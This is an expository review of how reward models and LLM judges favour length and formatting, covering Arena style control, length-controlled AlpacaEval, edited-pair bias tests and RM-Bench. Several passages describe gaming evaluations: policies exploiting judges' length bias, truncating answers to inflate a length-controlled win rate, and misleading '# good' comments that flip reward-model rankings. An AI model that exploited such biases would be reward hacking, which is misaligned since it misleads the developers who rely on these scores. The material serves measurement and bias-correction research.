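*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) measured how often the longer answer wins, which an average gap of 32 words doesn't show. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback.) It used a deliberately simple baseline, a "reward model" that always prefers the longer answer. The paper's two-part benchmark is called Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE).

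The first part has 16,038 Arena votes by 6,120 people on answers from 20 leading language models. The second part has 2,555 prompts from existing tests of general knowledge, mathematics, science, programming and instruction-following, where a program can check each answer. For each prompt, one of four language models wrote 32 answers. Frick and colleagues dropped most prompts on which nearly all the answers were right or nearly all were wrong, then paired correct answers with incorrect ones from the same model.

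The table compares the baseline with some of the reward models on the human votes. The last column gives the rank correlation between each scorer's ranking of the 20 language models and the ranking from the votes.

| Scorer | Agreement with all votes | Agreement when the shorter answer won | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 66.6% | 55.8% | 0.93 |
| Starling-RM-34B | 62.9% | 39.2% | 0.81 |
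| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 60.6% | 56.8% | 0.89 |
| Always the longer answer | 59.8% | 6.1% | 0.34 |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 59.3% | 62.7% | 0.86 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 56.6% | 54.5% | 0.95 |

The baseline agreed with 59.8 percent of the votes, more than five of the 13 reward models that Frick and colleagues tested. (Its 6.1 percent in the middle column should be zero by definition. Presumably the baseline and the subset count length a little differently.)

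Starling and Nemotron differ in accuracy by less than four points on all votes, but by 23 points on votes where the shorter answer won. If that subset contains every vote for a shorter answer, Starling must have agreed with roughly 80 percent of the votes for longer answers, and Nemotron with about 57 percent. Starling's scores evidently favour length or something correlated with it. Nemotron's do not, which lowers its accuracy on this test because people chose the longer answer more often.

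Rank correlations separate the baseline from real reward models much better than agreement with single votes does. Single votes are noisy, and even the best combination of LLM judges matched only 68.6 percent of them. This noise averages out over thousands of votes, but a fixed preference for length does not. The baseline therefore ranks the 20 models badly, while the Skywork model ranks them almost perfectly despite having the lowest agreement with single votes.

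On answers whose correctness can be checked, the longer-answer baseline is about as accurate as guessing, or less. Its accuracy was 0.48 on general knowledge, 0.50 on mathematics, 0.48 on science and 0.52 on instruction-following. On MBPP-Plus, a set of programming problems, it was 0.31, so the longer answer was the wrong one in 69 percent of pairs. The mean over the five tests was 0.46.

The contrast is sharpest for code. In the Arena votes on coding prompts, people chose the longer answer about 61 percent of the time. The two results come from different situations, so the votes don't necessarily show a preference for padding. An Arena vote compares two different models, and the stronger one may also write more. Many Arena users also want an explanation along with the program, which a test of working code doesn't measure. PPE does show that length is no general sign of correctness among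 answers by the same model, which are what a reward model scores in best-of-N sampling and reinforcement learning.

### From a slight preference to a strong correlation

The same baseline appeared a year earlier in *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023), a study of how reward models learn to favor length. The researchers trained reward models from a 7-billion-parameter Llama model on three datasets. WebGPT has human ratings of long answers to questions, Stack ranks answers on technical forums by upvotes, and RLCD has dialogue replies that a language model wrote to be either helpful or unhelpful. They then measured the correlation between length and reward across eight answers to the same prompt.

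| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of always picking the longer answer | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Accuracy of the reward model | 61.5% | 70% | 80% |
| Correlation of its reward with length | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Accuracy after balancing the training data | 52.6% | 61.9% | 73.1% |
| Correlation after balancing | −0.13 | −0.09 | 0.62 |

In WebGPT, the longer answer won only 55.7 percent of the time, yet the reward had a correlation of 0.72 with length. Both can be true because correlation measures how much of the variation in reward follows length, not how large the length bonus is. If a reward model learns a small bonus for length and very little else, most of the variation in its scores will come from length. Singhal and colleagues found signs of this. On most training pairs, the reward models gave the two answers nearly equal scores, and their confident predictions,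 including the wrong ones, mostly followed length.

To balance the data, Singhal and colleagues removed pairs until longer and shorter answers won equally often at each size of length difference. The correlation with length disappeared on two datasets, but accuracy fell on all three. On WebGPT it fell to 52.6 percent, lower than the accuracy of always picking the longer answer. The drop may be partly due to having fewer training pairs and partly to test data in which longer answers still won more often. Adding pairs in which the "rejected" answer came from a different prompt worked better. This lowered the correlations to between 0.35 and 0.43 without lowering accuracy on any dataset, so at least some of the dependence on length was unnecessary.

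Singhal and colleagues then replaced the reward model with a formula that rewarded only closeness to a target length. The resulting policies beat the starting model in 56, 59 and 64 percent of comparisons on the three datasets, compared with 58, 58 and 63 percent for policies trained with the real reward models. LLM judges picked the winners and may have favoured length themselves, but that can't fully explain the results, because choosing the longest of eight answers from the starting model produced even longer text on WebGPT and RLCD and won only 48 and 52 percent there. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the penalty for drifting from the starting model steered training towards more descriptive answers and away from repetitive filler. The models were small by later standards, and the results are better evidence of the weaknesses of reward models in 2023 than of those in current ones.

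### Style control on Arena

If voters favour long answers, a language model can climb a leaderboard by writing more. Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, introduced a correction in August 2024. LMSYS, the research group that then ran the site, describes it in *Does style matter?* (2024).

The ordinary Arena ranking uses the Bradley–Terry formula, with a language model's strength β in place of an answer's reward. A logistic regression finds the strengths that best fit all the votes. Style control adds four terms to the same regression:

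P(A beats B) = σ(β_A − β_B + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄).

The z values describe how the two answers differ in length, lists, headers and bold text. For length, the calculation starts from

(length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B),

with length in tokens. Dividing by the sum makes the difference proportional. Answers of 500 and 520 tokens differ by only 0.02 on this scale, while answers of 20 and 40 tokens differ by 0.33. LMSYS then normalised each feature so that the four coefficients would be comparable.

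The regression estimates the model strengths β and the style coefficients together. If long answers win more often than their models' strengths can explain, the regression raises the length coefficient γ₁ and assigns lower strengths to models that usually write long answers. The style-controlled leaderboard ranks the models by β alone, as if the two answers in every pair had the same length and formatting.

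| What the regression controls | Length | Lists | Headers | Bold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length and markdown | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Markdown only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |

In LMSYS's regression, a difference of one unit in normalised length (one standard deviation, if LMSYS normalised in the usual way) raises the longer answer's chance of winning from 50 to about 56 percent when the two models are equally strong. A one-unit difference in lists raises the chance for the answer with more lists to less than 51 percent. The coefficient for lists is more than three times as large when the regression leaves out length, because long answers tend to have more lists and the list term then picks up part of the effect of length.

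The adjustment moved some models a long way.

| Model | Original rank | Length only | Markdown only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |

ChatGPT-4o-latest stayed first throughout. LMSYS lists Llama-3.1-405B among the models that rose substantially, but its overall rank did not change, and on hard prompts it rose only from fourth to third. Claude 3 Opus gained eight places from controlling markdown alone and only two from controlling length alone, which suggests that its plain formatting lost it more votes than its short answers did. A small formatting coefficient can therefore still change the rank of a model whose formatting is unusual.

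In April 2025, Arena extended the method to emojis and tone, using a language model to classify each response's tone from very negative to very positive. Very positive responses beat neutral ones 64 percent of the time. Very negative responses also did surprisingly well, beating neutral ones 54 percent of the time, probably because some users ask a chatbot to insult them. With the new controls, Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick fell, and Claude 3.7 rose. Earlier that month, the site's operators had said that Meta should have made it clearer that this Llama version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025).

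Arena's main text leaderboard still used style control by default on 28 October 2026, according to LLM Reference's *Chatbot Arena*, an independent tracker. Arena's leaderboard for search-based answers, however, went back to the ordinary formula in August 2025 because style had different effects there, according to LMArena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2025). Scale AI's competing leaderboard has also adopted a style-control step, according to its *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025).

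The adjustment changes only the ranking, so raw Arena votes still reflect voters' preference for length. This preference affects any reward model trained or tested on those votes, as in PPE.

### Length-controlled AlpacaEval

On AlpacaEval, the source of most of RewardBench's Chat pairs, a model answers 805 instructions, and GPT-4 Turbo judges each answer against one that GPT-4 Turbo wrote itself. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, adjusted the resulting win rates to estimate what they would be if the model's answers were as long as the baseline's. Their regression predicts the judge's preference for model m over baseline b on instruction x as

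σ( θ_m − θ_b + φ · tanh( (len_m − len_b) / s ) + (ψ_m − ψ_b) γ_x ).

The first part, θ_m − θ_b, is the general difference in strength between the two models. The last part allows for the difficulty of the instruction, γ_x, which may affect the two models differently. In the length term, s is the standard deviation of the length differences, and φ sets how much length matters for this model. Because tanh flattens out, an answer two standard deviations longer gets only a little more credit than one that is one standard deviation longer (0.96 against 0.76).

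Dubois and colleagues compute the length-controlled win rate by setting the length term to zero and averaging the predictions over all instructions. As an invented example, suppose a model has a strength difference of −0.5 and φ = 0.8, and its answers are always one standard deviation longer than the baseline's. Ignoring instruction difficulty, its raw win rate is σ(−0.5 + 0.61), or about 53 percent, and its length-controlled win rate is σ(−0.5), or about 38 percent.

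The length-controlled win rate is harder to manipulate than the raw one. When Dubois and colleagues told the baseline model to be concise or detailed, its raw win rate against its own standard answers ranged from 22.9 to 64.3 percent, while its length-controlled rate ranged only from 41.9 to 51.6 percent. The length-controlled rate can still be manipulated somewhat. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024), for example, reports rates between 23 and 29 percent for a single model, depending on the length it was told to aim for. A cruder trick is to cut answers to a few characters except where they are already good and about as long as the baseline's, so that the regression attributes the losses to length. This raised a win rate from 3.7 to 25.9 percent, and a safeguard that Dubois and colleagues added reduced the inflated rate only to 12.2 percent.

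The June 2023 version of GPT-4, whose answers were little more than half as long as the baseline's, rose 20 places as its win rate increased from 15.8 to 30.2 percent. The biggest losses were among open models trained on preferences. One of them, a Mistral model from Snorkel tuned with the reward model PairRM, wrote the longest answers of the leading models and fell eight places. Dubois and colleagues consider this consistent with open models having exploited the judge's length bias.

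The rank correlation between AlpacaEval and Arena rose from 0.94 to 0.98 with length control. The comparison covers 38 models, and its p-value of 0.07 falls a little short of the usual standard for significance. Arena had no style control yet, so its rankings still reflected voters' own preference for longer answers. Removing the effect of length brought the judge, GPT-4 Turbo, closer to these voters, probably because it had favoured length even more than they did. The higher correlation therefore doesn't show that the best weight for length is zero.

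### When length carries information

Both adjustments could remove the effect of quality along with bias. LMSYS gives the example of an answer to a reasoning question that explains its steps, which makes it longer and may also make it better. The regression includes length but not the quality of the explanation, so the estimated effect of length can include the effect of both.

LMSYS treats length as a possible confounder, a factor that affects votes apart from the model's ability, whereas Dubois and colleagues call it a mediator, a step through which the model's behaviour affects the verdict. If a model adds a useful paragraph, the extra length results from its better answer, and comparing answers "at equal length" means imagining the answer with that paragraph, or something equally long, removed. Arena also estimates one length coefficient for all models, so a model that writes useful explanations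 loses as much credit per unit of length as one that pads.

Hu and colleagues divide the quality of an answer into desirability, which covers correctness, consistency and lack of toxicity and doesn't depend on length, and "information mass", the amount of information in the text, which they estimate with conditional entropy. When they repeated GPT-4's answer three times, the text tripled in length but gained no information, and it won less than half of its comparisons with the original. Asking GPT-4 for unrelated detail also lowered its win rate, while asking for comprehensive, relevant answers raised it. GPT-4 was also the judge in these tests, and although it has a known length bias, it didn't reward repetition or unrelated detail. The split is less clean than the definitions suggest, though, because information mass itself rises with word count.

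Hu and colleagues also had people judge GPT-4's answers, which allows a direct check on length control. The model answered the AlpacaEval questions under three instructions: to be concise, to be detailed, or to be detailed, relevant and logical ("Quality Enhancement"). The first three columns of results use AlpacaEval's usual reference answers. For the last column, people compared each answer with a reference from the same length band, such as 200 to 400 words.

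| Instruction | People | GPT-4 judge | GPT-4 judge, length-controlled | People, reference of similar length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | 10.8 | 16.0 | 35.2 | 29.6 |
| Detailed | 61.6 | 65.8 | 54.1 | 56.0 |
| Quality Enhancement | 66.7 | 70.2 | 49.4 | 58.9 |

Length-controlled win rates differ from people's ordinary preferences by up to 24 points, and Hu and colleagues conclude that the metric is unreliable. That comparison is a little unfair, since the metric is meant to estimate preferences at equal length. The last column, where the references are about as long as the answers, is a fairer comparison. Against it, the length-controlled rate is 5.6 points too high for concise answers, 1.9 too low for detailed ones and 9.5 too low for Quality Enhancement. People still preferred the Quality Enhancement answers to references of similar length, but the regression removed their whole advantage.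 This is fairly direct evidence that adjusting for length can remove real differences in quality, though GPT-4 wrote the matched references to a word limit, which may have made them worse.

There is also evidence that voters make real mistakes. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji asked crowd workers, experts and language models to compare deliberately flawed answers. The raters sometimes preferred an answer with factual errors to one that was too short or had grammatical mistakes. A regression on length combines these misjudgments and justified preferences for fuller answers in a single coefficient.

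Reward-model scores are just as hard to interpret from observation. Hu and colleagues scored the concise, original and detailed GPT-4 answers with ten reward models, and all ten gave the detailed answers the highest average score and the concise ones the lowest. They describe this as length bias, but the detailed answers also contained more information and people ranked the three kinds of answer in the same order, so scoring based on content would produce the same pattern.

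## Tests that change only the formatting of an answer

Votes and leaderboards can't fully separate style from quality, because the competing answers differ in both. Edited pairs are meant to solve this. A researcher removes a single feature, such as bold text, from an answer and has a reward model or LLM judge compare the edited version with the original. The win rate is the share of pairs in which the version with the feature wins. If the content is the same, a scorer unaffected by the feature should have a win rate near 50 percent.

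### Removing one feature at a time

Zhang and colleagues built such pairs for six features. They had seven open language models answer prompts from Arena, kept answers that contained a given feature, and removed that feature to make 200 pairs per feature. A tie counted as half a win. The table shows the win rates, in percent, for five of the seven scorers they tested.

| Scorer | Bold | Lists | Emojis | Exclamation marks | Links | Affirmative tone |
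|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo (LLM judge) | 89.5 | 75.8 | 86.8 | 80.5 | 87.3 | 88.8 |
| Skywork-Critic-Llama-3.1-8B (LLM judge) | 99.3 | 88.8 | 97.3 | 77.8 | 75.0 | 85.0 |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 98.0 | 50.5 | 55.0 | 34.5 | 27.0 | 28.5 |
| FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM | 95.5 | 68.5 | 15.0 | 28.5 | 64.5 | 59.5 |
| OffsetBias-RM-Llama-3-8B | 77.5 | 84.0 | 28.0 | 38.0 | 62.0 | 30.5 |

With 200 pairs, chance can move a win rate about 7 points in either direction, so any rate between 43 and 57 percent is compatible with no preference. ArmoRM is in that range for lists and emojis, but it scored the bold version higher in 98 percent of pairs, a bias that a test of lists alone would have missed.

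Zhang and colleagues mostly treat a win rate as a bias only when it is above 50 percent. They describe FsfairX as biased towards every feature except emojis and exclamation marks. But removing emojis raised its score in 85 percent of pairs, so it has a strong preference against them. Many users might welcome a policy that learned from this reward model to avoid emojis, but that would still be a format preference.

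The win rates of judges and reward models are not quite comparable, because a judge can call a tie and a reward model almost never gives two answers the same score. GPT-4 Turbo chose the bold version in 80 percent of pairs, chose the plain version in 1 percent, and called the rest ties. For lists, it called a tie in 53 percent of pairs. A reward model with almost no preference for lists would still have scored one answer higher in nearly all of those pairs. (GPT-4 Turbo chose the list in 44.5 percent of pairs, which implies a win rate of 71.0 percent, slightly different from the one in the paper's other table.)

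### Fixing one bias at a time

OffsetBias-RM is a version of FsfairX that its developers trained further on data meant to counter several known biases. Its preference for bold text is weaker than FsfairX's, with a win rate of 77.5 percent compared with 95.5 percent, but its preference for lists is stronger, at 84 percent compared with 68.5 percent. The difference for lists is too large to attribute to sampling error. The win rates for emojis and exclamation marks moved closer to 50 percent, while a slight preference for an affirmative tone became a clear preference against it. The average distance from 50 percent across the six features fell only from 24 percentage points to 21.

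According to Zhang and colleagues, the OffsetBias data didn't explicitly address formatting. The result therefore shows that correcting some biases can leave others in place or make them worse, not that a format correction failed. It is unclear from the win rates why the preference for lists grew. The new training pairs may have had more lists in their chosen answers, or the reward model may have come to rely more on lists once other cues were less useful. In either case, developers who tested only for the biases they meant to correct would have missed the change.

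### Changing both answers

Wu and colleagues built reWordBench by applying 28 kinds of change to items from RewardBench, editing both answers in each pair. They then checked whether the better answer still scored higher. Editing both answers makes the test less sensitive to imperfect edits. Putting an answer in quotation marks might justify a slightly lower score, but if both answers are in quotation marks, their ranking shouldn't change.

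The tests covered seven reward models and three LLM judges, all from the top of the RewardBench leaderboard in December 2024. The table shows the percentage accuracy of three of the reward models before and after five of the changes.

| Change | Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 | InternLM2-20B-reward | Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spaces around punctuation | 92 → 91 | 89 → 89 | 85 → 82 |
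| Paraphrase | 91 → 75 | 88 → 80 | 83 → 68 |
| Answer formats swapped (math) | 95 → 73 | 94 → 95 | 91 → 71 |
| "# bad" after every line of both programs | 93 → 93 | 96 → 94 | 80 → 60 |
| "# bad" in the correct program, "# good" in the wrong one | 93 → 22 | 96 → 56 | 80 → 39 |

Of the tests described here, swapping the answer formats best isolates the effect of formatting. In RewardBench's math pairs, every correct solution puts its final answer in a LaTeX box, and every wrong one puts it under the heading "# Answer". A reward model can therefore identify the correct solution from the layout of its last line, as well as from the difference between human and machine writing. Wu and colleagues swapped the two layouts. The smaller Skywork model and InternLM2-20B had almost the same accuracy before the swap but were 22 points apart after it. One of them had relied on the box, which no one could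 have detected from the original scores.

The drop from 95 to 73 percent somewhat overstates how much the layout had helped the Skywork model. Swapping the layouts turns pairs in which the layout favored the correct answer into pairs in which it favors the wrong one, so the drop reflects both a lost advantage and a new handicap. Removing both layouts would probably have lowered its accuracy less. The 73 percent is also an imperfect measure of the model's mathematical ability, because people still wrote all the correct solutions.

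The code comments are a more adversarial test. They don't affect what a program does, but a comment that calls a line bad is a claim about quality, so its effect on a reward model's score isn't due to formatting alone. Some of the accuracy lost on the paraphrases may also come from changes in content, because Llama-3-70B wrote them and Wu and colleagues checked their meaning only on a small scale.

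Under 18 of the 28 changes, the reward model with the highest original accuracy no longer ranked first among the seven.

### Rewriting twice

Removing bold text only requires deleting a few asterisks. But to change an answer's length, researchers usually ask a language model to rewrite it, and the rewrite tends to differ in other ways too, such as corrected spelling, a tidier layout or a different tone. Comparing the original with the rewrite then measures all of these changes together.

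Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, proposed rewriting the answer a second time to restore the feature, and comparing the two rewrites with each other. If R is the reward, the estimates for an answer that has the feature are

single rewrite: R(original) − R(feature removed)

double rewrite: R(feature removed, then restored) − R(feature removed).

Both texts in the second comparison have been through the rewriting model, so whatever it does to every text should cancel out.

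Researchers tested the method on a feature that shouldn't affect the score, whether a film review starts with a vowel. They added typos only to reviews that did, and GPT-4o corrected the typos while rewriting, although it hadn't been asked to. In one example, the original scored −7.6 and both rewrites scored −5.6. The single-rewrite estimate, which compares the original with a rewrite, is −2.0, as if the reward model penalized opening vowels. The double-rewrite estimate, which compares the two rewrites, is zero. Over the whole dataset, the single-rewrite estimate moved further from zero as typos became more frequent, while the double-rewrite estimate stayed close to zero.

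The same problem affects measurements of length bias. One answer in the study is an untidy list of the advantages of solid-state drives, run together with hyphens. ArmoRM scored it 0.134. GPT-4o's longer version, which also had a cleaner layout, scored 0.174, and GPT-4o's shortened rewrite of that version scored 0.163. The apparent gain from length is 0.040 with one rewrite but only 0.010 with two. About three quarters of the 0.040 came from changes that remained after the shortening, probably including the cleaner layout.

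The unintended changes cancel only if they are equally likely in both directions and their effect on the reward simply adds to the effect of the feature. The first condition is doubtful for length. GPT-4o was instructed to make an answer longer and "change *nothing* else", which is hardly possible because added words add content. If the longer version contains more information, the second rewrite removes that information along with the length, and the estimate still combines the effects of length and information.

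Reber and colleagues also compared their method with the naive approach of subtracting the average reward of short answers from that of long ones. The naive estimates of length bias were much larger for several leading reward models, and they suggest that reported length bias may be mainly an artefact of such comparisons. They found that OffsetBias-RM had improved less on length than it seemed to, and that it may have started to penalise complexity. This fits its uneven results on Zhang and colleagues' pairs.

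### Comparing reward models with people

An indifferent scorer has a win rate of 50 percent, but that is the right target only if readers are indifferent too. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) had people and models judge the same edited pairs. They used double rewriting to vary five features: length, structure (mainly lists), jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. Each feature had 100 pairs, and the majority of three human judgments decided each pair. They tested four reward models, all trained on the Skywork preference data, and three LLM judges.

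| Feature | Reward models chose the version with more of it | People chose the version with more of it |
|---|---|---|
| Structure | 89.5% | About the same |
| Length | 60.1% | 33.7% |
| Jargon | 47.5% | 20.9% |

Compared with people, the reward models were biased towards jargon but not much towards structure. People and reward models favoured structured answers to about the same degree, but people chose the jargon-heavy version only a fifth of the time, while the reward models chose it about half the time. Measuring bias as distance from a 50 percent win rate would instead suggest a heavy bias towards structure and almost none towards jargon.

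A model and human raters could prefer a feature equally often and still disagree about individual pairs, so Bharadwaj and colleagues also calculated a miscalibration rate, the share of pairs in which the model and the human majority chose different versions. For the reward models, this rate was about 13 percent for structure and more than 50 percent for jargon and vagueness. The average over all features and models was 39.4 percent.

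Some of that disagreement is noise in the human votes. The published agreement score counts a unanimous vote as 1 and a two-to-one vote as two thirds, so its minimum is 67 percent. For length, the score was 71.9 percent, which implies that only about 16 percent of the votes were unanimous, little or no more than random voting would produce. People still fairly clearly preferred the shorter versions overall, but the majority vote on any single pair is an unreliable standard. For structure, about 42 percent of the votes were unanimous.

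The human results have other weaknesses. Annotators were told to pay close attention to "the content and formatting of the responses", which may have made them give formatting more weight than an ordinary reader would. For vagueness, the three annotators were the researchers themselves, because the questions required specialist knowledge. The published prompt for undoing the structure edit is a copy of the one for sycophancy. This is probably a misprint, since otherwise the two versions would barely have differed in structure.

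Treating a preference that people share as a bias can make a reward model worse. Bharadwaj and colleagues fine-tuned the reward models on pairs in which the rejected answer had the unwanted feature. For structure, the win rate fell by 10 points, to below the human rate, and miscalibration rose from 12.6 to 17.3 percent. With 100 pairs, that rise is well within the margin of error, but there was little miscalibration to correct. For jargon, where the reward models and people had differed widely, miscalibration fell by 17 points, with a margin of error that excludes zero.

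### Giving the worse answer an advantage

All the pairs described so far, except those in reWordBench, contain two versions of the same answer. In *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) instead added distracting features to pairs of different answers that people had already compared. Their benchmark, JudgeBiasBench, covers 12 kinds of bias, including length and "beauty" (attractive formatting). For each kind, they edited 500 pairs sampled from HelpSteer3-Preference, a large set of human comparisons. One illustration of beauty bias sets the plain statement that 0.9 is greater than 0.11 against the opposite claim in bold type under the heading "Analysis Summary".

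A scorer can fail such a pair because it prefers the formatting or because it can't compare decimals. To separate these causes, Zhou and colleagues count only pairs that the scorer ranked correctly before the edit. The earlier benchmark in *Justice or Prejudice?* (2024) measured how often an LLM judge's decision stayed the same after an edit, so a judge that chose the wrong answer both times counted as robust.

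However, if a test counts only rankings that were correct before the edit, random changes in score can also look like bias, because those rankings can only stay correct or become wrong. An LLM judge may even change its decision when the input hasn't changed. *Justice or Prejudice?* measured this separately by asking for the same judgment twice, and a bias score is easier to interpret next to such a baseline.

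Zhou and colleagues tested 11 LLM judges and 7 reward models, and found substantial biases in both groups that varied by model. They also had a strong language model check the edited pairs, and discarded those in which its preference had reversed. This removes edits that changed which answer was better. But if the checking model is itself biased toward attractive formatting, the check also removes the pairs in which formatting is most persuasive, so the benchmark underestimates the bias.

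In *BIASREDUCER*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) edited the final layer of five reward models to reduce their dependence on attributes such as length and confidence. Accuracy on JudgeBiasBench rose by 6.9 points on average. Since the rest of each model stayed the same, some of the original errors probably came from how the models weighted such attributes rather than from an inability to tell good answers from bad ones.

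### What an edit leaves unequal

Formatting edits differ in how well they preserve content. Deleting bold markers leaves every word in place, but removing a link may remove the source of a claim. Turning a numbered list into a paragraph can make the steps harder to follow, and an instruction such as "repeat steps 2 to 4" no longer makes sense without the numbers. An 84 percent win rate for lists therefore reflects both a preference for how lists look and any credit they get for being easier to use. Zhang and colleagues had no human judgments of their edited pairs, so they couldn't separate the two.

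The choice of starting answers also matters. Zhang and colleagues removed lists from answers that a language model had originally written with them, and many of those answers probably suited a list. Adding a list to an answer written in paragraphs is a different test. Reber and colleagues estimated the effects of adding and removing a feature separately, and they warn that the two can differ substantially. We therefore can't infer from a high win rate in a removal test how a reward model would react if a policy started putting lists everywhere.

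### Why a win rate doesn't measure size

ArmoRM's win rate for bold text is 98 percent, but a win rate, like accuracy, doesn't measure the margin between two rewards, so bold text may be adding 0.001 points to the reward or 10.

Suppose that bold text changes the reward by an amount d, which varies between pairs with mean μ and standard deviation s. If d follows a normal distribution, then

win rate = P(d > 0) = Φ(μ / s),

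where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A win rate of 98 percent means that μ is about twice s. So the bonus for bold is consistent, but it may still be tiny.

Whether the bonus causes errors depends on the quality gap between the two answers. Say the better answer leads by g points on content, and the worse one is in bold. The ranking is wrong if d is greater than g. With g = 1, μ = 0.205 and s = 0.1, this practically never happens. If μ and s are both ten times larger, the win rate is still 98 percent, but the worse answer now wins about 85 percent of these comparisons.

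Reber and colleagues avoid part of this problem by dividing the average change in reward by the spread of the rewards, which puts different reward models on a common scale. But this doesn't compare the formatting bonus with the gap between a right and a wrong answer to the same prompt, especially since some of the spread comes from differences between prompts, which don't affect which answer wins.

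Zhang and colleagues give two examples in which formatting outweighed quality. In one, the question was how long a shadow a 60-metre building casts when the sun is 22 degrees above the horizon. Both answers reached the correct figure of about 148.5 metres. GPT-4 preferred the slightly more rigorous one, but switched to the other when the researchers put parts of it in bold. Here the formatting outweighed only a small difference between two correct answers. A benchmark has to vary both correctness and style, as RM-Bench does, to measure how often formatting can make a wrong answer win.

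## RM-Bench: correct and incorrect answers in three styles

For each prompt in RM-Bench, Liu and colleagues prepared a correct answer and an incorrect one, each in three styles: concise text, detailed plain text, and detailed text with markdown (the symbols that produce headers, bold text and lists). A reward model scores all six answers, and each correct version is compared with each incorrect version. The same error therefore appears in nine pairs: three where the styles match, three where the correct answer has the more elaborate style, and three where the incorrect answer does.

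### Where the answers come from

Most of RM-Bench's prompts come from sources that RewardBench also uses, including AlpacaEval, MATH, HumanEvalPack and XSTest. GPT-4o wrote both answers for most of RM-Bench, whereas RewardBench's chat pairs compare a strong model's answer with a weak model's.

| Domain | Items | Correct answer | Incorrect answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 129 | GPT-4o's answer | The same answer with a planted factual error |
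| Math | 529 | A GPT-4o solution with the right result | A GPT-4o solution with a wrong result |
| Code | 228 | A GPT-4o program that passes the tests | A GPT-4o program that fails them |
| Safety, should respond | 157 | GPT-4o's helpful answer | A refusal by GPT-4o under an over-cautious system prompt |
| Safety, should refuse | 284 | GPT-4o's refusal | A harmful answer by an "uncensored" Llama 3.1 8B |

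For chat, Liu and colleagues started with 519 factual prompts from AlpacaEval. They had GPT-4o insert errors into its own answers, using a long prompt with 23 worked examples of errors, such as giving the human knee three cruciate ligaments instead of two. People then checked both versions, and most prompts were dropped because the original answer was wrong or the attempt to insert an error had failed.

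In math and code, RM-Bench uses GPT-4o's own mistakes as the incorrect answers rather than inserting errors deliberately. GPT-4o answered each problem several times, and RM-Bench used reference answers or unit tests to label each attempt correct or incorrect. It excludes problems that GPT-4o always or never solved, so the remaining errors are on problems GPT-4o can sometimes solve.

The item counts come from the paper's table of statistics, but the table's count of 129 chat items is doubtful. The paper's text gives 183, and the published chat percentages fit only 183.

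GPT-4o's default answers were already long and formatted, so they became the markdown versions. GPT-4o then removed the markdown to make the plain versions, and summarised those to make the concise ones. The table shows the average number of tokens in the correct and incorrect answers.

| Domain | Concise | Detailed | Detailed with markdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 40 / 40 | 351 / 406 | 423 / 489 |
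| Math | 319 / 321 | 500 / 504 | 720 / 720 |
| Code | 503 / 488 | 628 / 623 | 664 / 658 |
| Safety | 25 / 29 | 172 / 183 | 385 / 438 |

In chat, concise answers are about a ninth as long as detailed ones, but in code they are four fifths as long. The incorrect chat answers are also about 16 percent longer than the correct ones in both detailed styles, so a reward model that scores longer answers higher is at a slight disadvantage in chat even when the styles match.

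### Nine comparisons and three scores

Liu and colleagues arrange the nine comparisons in a table and average them in groups of three.

| | Incorrect: concise | Incorrect: detailed | Incorrect: markdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Correct: concise** | Normal | Hard | Hard |
| **Correct: detailed** | Easy | Normal | Hard |
| **Correct: markdown** | Easy | Easy | Normal |

Let a(s, t) be the accuracy when the correct answer has style s and the incorrect one has style t, with 1 for concise, 2 for detailed and 3 for markdown. Then

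Easy = ( a(2,1) + a(3,1) + a(3,2) ) / 3

Normal = ( a(1,1) + a(2,2) + a(3,3) ) / 3

Hard = ( a(1,2) + a(1,3) + a(2,3) ) / 3.

A scorer that always chose the fuller style and guessed when the styles matched would get 100 on Easy, 50 on Normal and 0 on Hard. A scorer that ignored style would get about the same score on all three.

A reward model can recognise correct answers and still have a low Hard score. Suppose it gives the correct answer 2, 3 and 4 points in the three styles, and the incorrect answer 1.5, 2.5 and 3.5. The correct answer scores half a point higher whenever the styles match, so Normal accuracy is 100 percent. But each step up in style adds a full point, so Easy accuracy is also 100 percent and Hard accuracy is zero.

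In this example, as with any reward model that scores answers separately, the average margin over the Easy and Hard comparisons together equals the average Normal margin. This is because each of the six rewards appears twice among the Easy and Hard comparisons and once among the Normal ones. A style preference therefore raises the Easy margins by as much as it lowers the Hard ones, and reducing the preference shifts margin back from Easy to Hard. Accuracy doesn't follow the same rule because it counts only which answer wins.

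### The 2024 results

Liu and colleagues published results for 36 models. Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B had the highest average accuracy, 70.1 percent. It scored 89.0 percent on Easy, 74.7 on Normal and 46.6 on Hard. The last figure is this one model's accuracy, although the abstract describes it as the "average performance" of leading models. Only ten models scored above 50 percent on Hard.

The domain scores are more informative than the total.

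| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 94.7 | 80.0 | 33.9 |
| Math | 87.6 | 65.9 | 28.4 |
| Code | 75.9 | 56.9 | 30.7 |
| Safety, should respond | 96.4 | 93.4 | 89.6 |
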